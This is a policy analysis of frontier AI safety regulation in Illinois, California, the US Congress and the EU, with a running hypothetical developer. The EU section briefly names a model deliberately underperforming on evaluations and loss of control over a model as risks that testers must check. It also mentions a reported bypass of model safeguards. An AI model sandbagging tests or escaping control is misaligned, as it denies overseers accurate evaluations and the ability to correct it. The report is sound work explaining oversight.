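Illinois's disclosure statement resembles New York's, but large developers must renew it every year. The transparency reports may contain little about testing in 2027, because large developers have to summarize only the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, and Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028. In practice, though, California's law already requires the same companies to publish both transparency reports and a framework.

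The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hired its auditor late in 2028 might not publish the first report until 2029.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened, the same deadline as in New York. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the narrow definition of an incident are the same as in both other states.

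OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California committee. A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to have the audit done or breaks its own framework. The act lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state agency has designated as equivalent, but the agency can designate only a law that requires similar outside audits.

### Why California started with the auditors

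California's legislature had tried several times to require AI audits, but the California committee concluded in July 2026 that no such requirement had ever become law in the state. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in 2025, and the committee lists bills on health care and companion chatbots that lost theirs too. Business groups had objected that there was no established profession to carry out the audits, no agreed standards and no way to punish misconduct.

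The legislature responded by creating rules for auditors first. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, on expert assessors, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, on a register of auditors. Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026. Bauer-Kahan also chairs the committee that analysed SB 813, so that analysis comes from people with an interest in the plan.

#### SB 813 and the independent verification organization

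Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide how organizations can apply, how to judge applicants, and how to suspend or remove an IVO. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text.

An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each year the IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding. It doesn't have to publish its findings about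 any particular model, so a developer that received a bad assessment could keep it private.

The law states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is therefore wrong. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) has an accurate headline, but the article refers to California's "new audit requirements". McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the system voluntary.

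Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom responded to alarm about rogue AI incidents with an order that revived parts of the bill vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An order to state agencies can't change SB 813, so hiring an IVO under that law remains voluntary.

#### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The final definition, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

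If Larkfield voluntarily hired a firm in 2029 to check whether it was following its framework, as SB 53 requires, the firm would have to register. An expert who only attacked the filter to see how well it worked would probably not have to, because that tests the filter's quality, not legal compliance. The two kinds of test may be hard to distinguish in practice. The law also leaves some doubt about whether a firm that audits a Californian developer for Illinois must register. Such a firm would be wise to do so, since the two states require nearly the same framework and the auditor would examine the same controls.

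To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any relevant certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. The agency gives the auditor a number without examining it, and must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Stricter rules apply once an auditor is registered. It can't check its own work, so a firm that designed Larkfield's filter controls couldn't audit them. It can't assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the audited area of the company during the previous 12 months. People working on an audit can't look for a job with the company while the audit is under way. The auditor must keep its supporting evidence for ten years.

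The auditor must also state in the report what they did not assess and where they lacked access or evidence. An auditor who had examined only Larkfield's chat app would have to say so. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. This is convenient for accounting firms, which already have well-developed rules about conflicts of interest. Accounting standards also require professional competence, but it is less certain that following them shows a firm understands virology tests.

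| | Illinois auditor | California IVO | California registered auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire one? | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No, but an auditor must register to do a covered audit from 2029 |
| Who approves it? | Nobody; the developer chooses | A state agency designates it | A state agency registers it |
| Competence | Demonstrated competence and access to specialists | The agency considers its expertise and methods | Its staff must together have the skills for the audit |
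| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest either way; fee can't depend on the result | Independent of the company; fee can't depend on the result | No tie that would impair independence; no checking its own work |
| Can the state remove it? | The act has no procedure | Yes | Yes |

Illinois requires an audit but places few limits on who may perform it. Audits are optional in California, though the state regulates the auditors. A developer could hire an auditor registered in California for its Illinois audit, and California's stricter conflict-of-interest rules would then apply if the work counted as a covered audit there.

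### The market for regulators

SB 813 draws on a proposal called a regulatory market. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures don't know enough about AI to write good technical rules, but that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to the public.

They propose that private regulators compete. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, then licenses private organizations that show they can achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one, so the regulators have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The government supervises the regulators and can take away the licence of one that fails.

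Regulators might compete by being lenient, because a strict regulator gives Larkfield a reason to choose an easier one if it can. Licensing is meant to prevent this. It could work for cars because accidents are common enough that the government will notice if cars under one regulator crash twice as often as cars under another.

Judging IVOs by their results would be much harder for catastrophic risks. Suppose one IVO approved a filter that stopped almost every dangerous request, while another approved one that a determined user could easily get past. Years might pass without a disaster under either, so the state would see the same result from both. It would have to inspect their methods, which requires the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

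The final version of SB 813 contains only part of the idea. The state will designate private assessors, but it won't set a result for them to achieve, and no company has to use one. A company might still hire an IVO to reassure its customers or insurers, but the original bill offered a much bigger incentive to do so.

### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

Under the plan McNerney introduced in March 2025, the Attorney General would have designated the private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system hurt someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence against a lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as "near total immunity".

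#### The case for the shield

Certification was voluntary, so the bill offered companies protection from lawsuits as a reason to seek it. That protection is valuable because a developer can't be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable care. If Larkfield could get it by meeting strict standards, it might spend more on safety. Experts could also update the standards faster than legislators could change a statute. A group of academics and civil society experts told the Senate committee that the bill would give companies more legal clarity and encourage them to meet up-to-date requirements.

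The argument depends heavily on the quality of the certificate. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies and thought that only a handful of organizations would qualify. It therefore stood to gain business from the bill, though that doesn't make the idea wrong.

#### The case against it

The committee objected that people take more care when they can be sued for carelessness. Once Larkfield had its certificate, it would have had little financial reason to look for new dangers. It might even have preferred not to look, because knowing about a problem could make later harm seem intentional.

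The shield would also have protected businesses that used a certified system. The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't win a negligence suit against either the company or the developer. They would have to prove intentional misconduct, which is very difficult.

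Another objection was that the certifying bodies would compete for customers and so have a reason to lower their standards. The bill had them audit their own independence. The Attorney General could revoke a body's designation, but the committee doubted that the office could monitor them all closely.

Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, argued that courts could already take good standards into account. A company could tell the court that it had followed them, and a person hurt by a company that had followed bad standards could still win. The group's members earn their living from such lawsuits, but their point is correct and is a strong reply to the claim that developers needed a shield to benefit from an assessment.

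#### How the shield disappeared

The Senate committee weakened the shield in April 2025. Under its amendment, which protected only developers, a certificate would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken due care. A court would have assumed that Larkfield was careful unless the injured person's evidence showed otherwise. In an ordinary negligence case the injured person already has to prove carelessness, so this version would probably have changed much less than the first.

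CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which keeps the bill's versions, shows that a later draft dropped the presumption. That draft also renamed the private bodies IVOs and put a new state commission in charge of them. Under the June 2026 version, the commission would write two sets of standards, one for basic legal compliance and another for developers that wanted to go well beyond it.

In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the shield with a sentence about lawsuits over harm from an AI system. Under that sentence, the fact that an audit followed an appropriate standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The legislature removed the commission and its standards in August but kept the sentence.

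Suppose someone used Larkfield's unfiltered business service to cause harm and a victim sued. Larkfield could cite an audit it had passed, and the victim's lawyer could reply that the auditor had looked only at the chat app. The court could then decide how much weight to give the audit. This should let a thorough audit help a careful company without letting a poor one protect a careless company. Consumer Attorneys of California said courts could already do something close to this.

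### What the software industry objected to

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still opposed SB 813 after the August changes. In a letter to McNerney, it argued that the state was creating official assessors before deciding which AI systems needed an outside assessment or what the assessors should look for. It preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems and run risk management programs.

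Supporters had already answered the argument about timing in July, when the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. The committee noticed that business groups had opposed earlier audit bills for much the same reason. If a state can't require audits until there are qualified auditors, and can't set qualifications until it requires audits, it will never do either. Illinois has also weakened the timing argument, because developers there will need auditors in 2028 whatever California does.

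The Business Software Alliance was also worried about quality. SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of successful assessments or accreditation from a recognized body. The agency only has to consider whether an applicant has suitable expertise, so customers and courts might trust the state's designation more than it deserves. The law gives the agency until 2028 to write proper criteria, which is a reasonable answer if the criteria are strict, but the statute doesn't guarantee that they will be.

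The group wanted California to use the standards of international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Supporters argued that a body able to revise its standards could keep up with the technology. The final law compromises by requiring the agency to consider existing standards and follow them "to the extent practicable". This should satisfy much of the objection, especially since the state no longer plans to write safety standards itself.

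The group's best argument was that SB 813 doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how, even though an audit is relevant in court if it followed a standard "identified" under the law. The agency must identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, and working groups will discuss others, so a judge might reasonably wonder whether a standard mentioned in a working group's report counts. The agency could clear this up by publishing a definite list of identified standards.

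The Business Software Alliance feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves in court. It asked for a rule that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove fault. SB 813's protection is narrower. Failing to follow a standard doesn't by itself create liability, but the bill doesn't mention companies that had no audit. Supporters may have wanted some of this pressure, since a voluntary system achieves little if nobody uses it.

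Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, although its trade group opposed them.

### Other states

Several other states have considered outside checks. Virginia's SB 384 provides for a feasibility study, a cautious start given how few auditors exist. In New York, S10373 in the Senate and A11636 in the Assembly would add outside verification, which the state's RAISE Act leaves out. In July, the industry group TechNet told the California committee about an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and warned that companies could face several incompatible sets of "best practices".

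Unlike the Illinois law, a Massachusetts Senate provision would have independent evaluators test the models themselves. Such an evaluator might find that Larkfield's filter worked badly even where it was running, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to look for.

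## What has been proposed for the United States as a whole?

No federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks or to publish the results. The federal government does test some models, but only with the developers' consent. Members of Congress have proposed several plans to change this, but none had become law as of December 2026. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

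### What is voluntary and what is binding

The main federal body for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their major new models before and after release. CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model, and it can't stop a release if the results are bad.

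President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, added another voluntary arrangement. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure how good frontier models are at cyberattacks. Developers can choose to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or approval, so Larkfield could decline to take part and still release its model.

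Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which do bind developers, to order Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards that could have exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the last of the controls on June 30. According to Mills, the United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Export controls let the government restrict a model, but they don't require anyone to test one or publish the results.

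### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan has since proposed revisions. The account below follows the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

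A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who would be in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; reports on risks from internal use |
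| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

Larkfield earns $2 billion a year, so three years at that rate would put it above both revenue thresholds. It would need an IVO only if it had also spent $10 billion on AI. The bill counts spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, but also requires revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing for sale would stay in the bottom tier and wouldn't even need a safety framework. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would be a problem if smaller models turned out to be dangerous.

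The bill is stronger than the state laws in some ways. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could end promises as vague as Stonebridge's. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

#### The audit and the assessment

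The compliance audit follows the Illinois law, in places almost word for word. Each large developer would choose its own auditor. The auditor wouldn't need a licence or have to judge whether the developer's safeguards were any good.

Very large developers would have to retain an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary to assess whether their frameworks, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough. If the IVO later learned something that overturned its findings, it would have to report again within a week. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to repeat a test.

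The measure of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test will be very hard to apply. Suppose Larkfield's model could speed up drug discovery, but a patient user could get past its virus filter one time in fifty. The IVO would have to put a value on the drugs and estimate the chance that someone who got past the filter would cause a disaster. A developer could also argue that enormous benefits justify an enormous risk.

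Under the bill, applicants propose their own methods and the Under Secretary decides whether those methods are good enough. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, because the right tests don't exist yet and someone has to develop them fast. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the same gap in criticizing a federal plan from OpenAI, whose evaluations and audits depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. Until those methods exist, the Under Secretary would have to license IVOs without a reliable way to tell a good method from a bad one.

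#### Access and immunity

A very large developer would have to give its IVO access to any unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A compliance auditor would have weaker rights, because the developer could forbid note-taking and copying, as in Illinois. The IVO would have to disclose any material limits on what it could examine.

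The public would get a redacted copy of the assessment, while the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the full version and the evidence behind it. Under the Illinois law, officials may get only the redacted copy of an audit.

The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct had caused it. An IVO that had followed the rules couldn't be guilty of willful misconduct. Unlike California's original SB 813, the bill would give developers no such protection.

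Without this immunity, a small firm might refuse the work, because it probably couldn't insure itself against a disaster costing billions of dollars. But the immunity also means that a careless IVO would face little risk of liability to the people it had failed. It could lose its licence, though the bill sets no fine even for an IVO that knowingly misleads the government in a report.

#### Emergency orders and penalties

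The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", including a model still in development or used only inside the company. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would get a chance to fix the problem first unless the Secretary decided there was no time. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

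The developer could ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds.

The power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, and it is imminent if it is "present or impending". The Secretary could therefore argue that Larkfield's unfiltered service posed an imminent catastrophic risk from the day it went on sale, though a court might read "imminent" closer to its ordinary meaning.

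On that narrower reading, if an IVO found Larkfield's safeguards inadequate, no one would clearly have the power to make the company improve them. Larkfield would have to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill doesn't plainly require it to carry them out.

These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another Commerce Department letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if the department justified it on that basis. Officials could probably still act on other national security grounds.

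A developer that violated its reporting, audit or assessment duties could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### What changed from the June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft also covered AI education, fraud, whistleblowers and data center energy use, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft already included IVOs, which would have monitored the most powerful models and reported at least twice a year.

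The sponsors changed who would be in charge between the June draft and the July bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes a plan to establish CAISI in law, under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The July bill gives the job to the new Under Secretary instead. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI and lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. CAISI could continue as it is, but without the secure legal basis that the June draft offered.

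Under the June draft, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner. The July bill instead lets the Commerce Secretary stop a release first and defend the decision afterwards.

The sponsors left out the whistleblower provisions as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that an employee would have no channel for reporting a violation. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents in confidence, but that wouldn't clearly help a Larkfield engineer who discovered the missing filter, because a missing filter isn't in itself an incident.

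### How the rival proposals differ

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Under the revision, the government would assign evaluators to developers, so Larkfield could no longer pick the IVO it expected to be easiest. The government could also order a developer to correct problems, which would address the uncertainty about whether developers must follow an IVO's recommendations.

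On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would include safety frameworks, incident reports, an outside check on developers' work and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three were still collecting advice on the wording.

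Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had not published the text. Their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

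Anthropic was circulating its own bill privately in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government would have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

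| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who could stop a release | Stronger state laws | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A licensed IVO that the developer chooses, and an unlicensed compliance auditor | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Displaced in three areas | Introduced in July |
| Trahan's revision | Evaluators assigned by the government | The government could order corrections; full text still to come | Preserved | Summary released on November 19 |
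| SAFE AI Act | An outside checker; details still to come | The government, in an emergency | Preserved | Outline released on November 19 |
| Senate draft | Still in dispute in September | The government, subject to challenge in court | Displaced | No text as of September 14 |
| Anthropic's bill | An evaluator that needs no licence | A court, at the government's request | Some displaced | Anthropic promised to revise it in October |

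The choice between an agency and a court matters most when time is short. If Larkfield's filter failed on a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model before a judge had read any evidence. Anthropic's approach would be slower but would better protect a company against a mistaken or political decision. Anthropic has an interest here, because it had to switch off two of its models after the Commerce Department's letter. Still, the department dropped those controls within three weeks, so it's reasonable to want quick outside review of such orders. A compromise would let the agency act first but give the developer a court hearing within days, whereas the FRONTIER Act could make a developer wait more than a month.

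Some bills would have the government do the testing itself. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on September 18, would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Mills. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes an older Senate bill that would prohibit developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. These bills avoid the question of which private evaluator to trust, but the government would need enough experts to test every major release.

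### One national standard or a federal minimum?

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, may be the hardest question to settle. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. Under the order, states whose AI rules conflicted with federal aims could also lose federal money. According to Mills, the order made exceptions for child safety, computing infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court, whereas Congress can displace state laws directly.

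For three years, the June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws.

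The July version is narrower but has no end date. It covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could also choose to help enforce the federal rules. California's rules for AI auditors might stay in force, because the bill displaces duties on developers and those rules mostly apply to auditors.

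In a July release carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors argue for a single standard on the grounds that developers shouldn't have to follow a patchwork of state rules. A developer usually sells the same model throughout the country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for all of them. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills on AI, though that count covers every kind of AI law. State rules on frontier safety still differ little, since the laws in California, New York and Illinois are nearly the same. The sponsors' case is stronger for the future, because states such as Massachusetts are considering quite different requirements.

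Supporters of a federal minimum want Congress to set rules that states can exceed. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. The dispute doesn't follow party lines. Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for Utah and other states to add their own safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is largely copied from Illinois, which is evidence that state experiments can be useful.

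Even people who want one national standard might object to the July bill's timing. Nothing in the text delays its preemption of state laws, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO, within a year after the first suitable one is licensed. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rule up to a year before the federal rule began. Capitol Releases quoted a commenter who welcomed the bill but asked its sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

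*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, warns that a court might strike down the federal disclosure rules and leave the preemption in place, so that neither the states nor the federal government could require disclosure. One sentence making the preemption depend on the federal rules would prevent this.

The July text is also ambiguous about existing state laws. It prohibits states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that its existing law isn't new. The sponsors clearly meant to include existing laws, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. Trahan's November revision would avoid much of this argument by preserving stronger state laws, but it would give up the uniform standard that the sponsors promised in July.

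## What must providers of the most advanced models show the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act is already binding across its whole market, while the US Congress is still debating federal rules. The Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models and reduce the risks they find. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. Companies give most of the evidence to the AI Office in confidence, and the public gets a summary at most.

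The Act contains little detail about how to test a model. That detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading Western developers have signed.

### Which models the duties cover

The duties fall on a model's provider, the company that places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Unlike the US state laws, the EU law defines this risk without a casualty or dollar threshold and includes harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

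The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, which could include one like OpenAI's o1-mini. There is no revenue threshold, so a start-up with one powerful model has the same basic duties as Google, although the Code lets smaller companies report in less detail.

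Larkfield's model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, thirty times the EU threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notification may be due before the model exists.

Larkfield could argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the European Commission's guidance. Open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

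### The four duties in the Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of these models to:

- evaluate the model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

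Article 55 doesn't specify a test, set a pass mark or mention outside evaluators. These models also don't go through the conformity assessment that high-risk AI systems must complete before sale.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Thirteen independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the AI Office and published it on July 10, 2025. More than 1,400 people and organizations took part in the drafting process, according to the European Commission. One of the Code's three chapters covers safety and security, and it is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. This account follows the text of that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

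#### The framework

A signatory must first write a safety framework that defines levels of risk, describes the safeguards each level requires, and estimates when the company will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of its current models. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the final version.

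At least once a year, the company must assess whether the framework is still good enough and whether it has followed it. These checks cover the same questions as an adequacy assessment and a compliance audit, but the company does both itself. Illinois will require an outsider to check whether the company has followed its framework.

The framework must also state who is responsible for what. One way to meet this requirement is to assign risk monitoring to a senior executive who doesn't also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for this requirement.

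#### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or democratic processes.

This list is broader than California's in two ways. It includes manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't cover. It also includes any model that makes large-scale cyberattacks much easier for malicious people, whether or not a human stays in charge, while SB 53 appears not to cover a model that advises a human hacker.

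#### Evaluating the model

For each risk, the company gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The evaluations must be accurate, repeatable by others, and informative about how the model behaves outside the test. They must also include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected abilities.

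Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities and guard against it deliberately underperforming. They must use the model at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse it. Larkfield therefore couldn't rely on the virology test alone if real attackers would give the model search tools and let it work for hours. It would also have to attack its own filter and consider whether the filter works as planned and whether anyone has switched it off.

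#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code sets no maximum level of risk. Each company defines its own levels. For the four listed risks, these levels must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for problems such as weak tests and failed safeguards.

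Stonebridge's promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" might be acceptable in California, but it would fall short of the Code because, unlike Larkfield's 22% trigger, it isn't measurable. Larkfield could still choose a 60% trigger if it could justify the number to the AI Office.

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict the model or take it off the market.

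#### The Model Report

By the day of release, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report. It has to include:

- a detailed justification for releasing the model, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, and how the testers got them;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
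- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

A company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends its justification immediately and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and Larkfield could have customers before any official has read it.

Even so, the report might have exposed Larkfield's missing filter. It must describe every version of the model on the market and how their safeguards differ, and the Code treats a model with different safeguards as a different version. To complete that part honestly, Larkfield would have had to check which services had the filter. California does not require this comparison in its transparency report.

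#### Updates, incidents and security

The company must update the report when it has good reason to think its justification no longer holds. If a deliberate change to a model calls for an update, the company must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the company will release a more capable one within a month, or the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

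The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

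If thieves copied Larkfield's model, Larkfield would have to tell the AI Office within five days, whereas California requires a report only if someone is hurt. But the missing filter alone would be at most a "near miss", not a serious incident. A near miss can require an update to the Model Report but has no deadline of its own.

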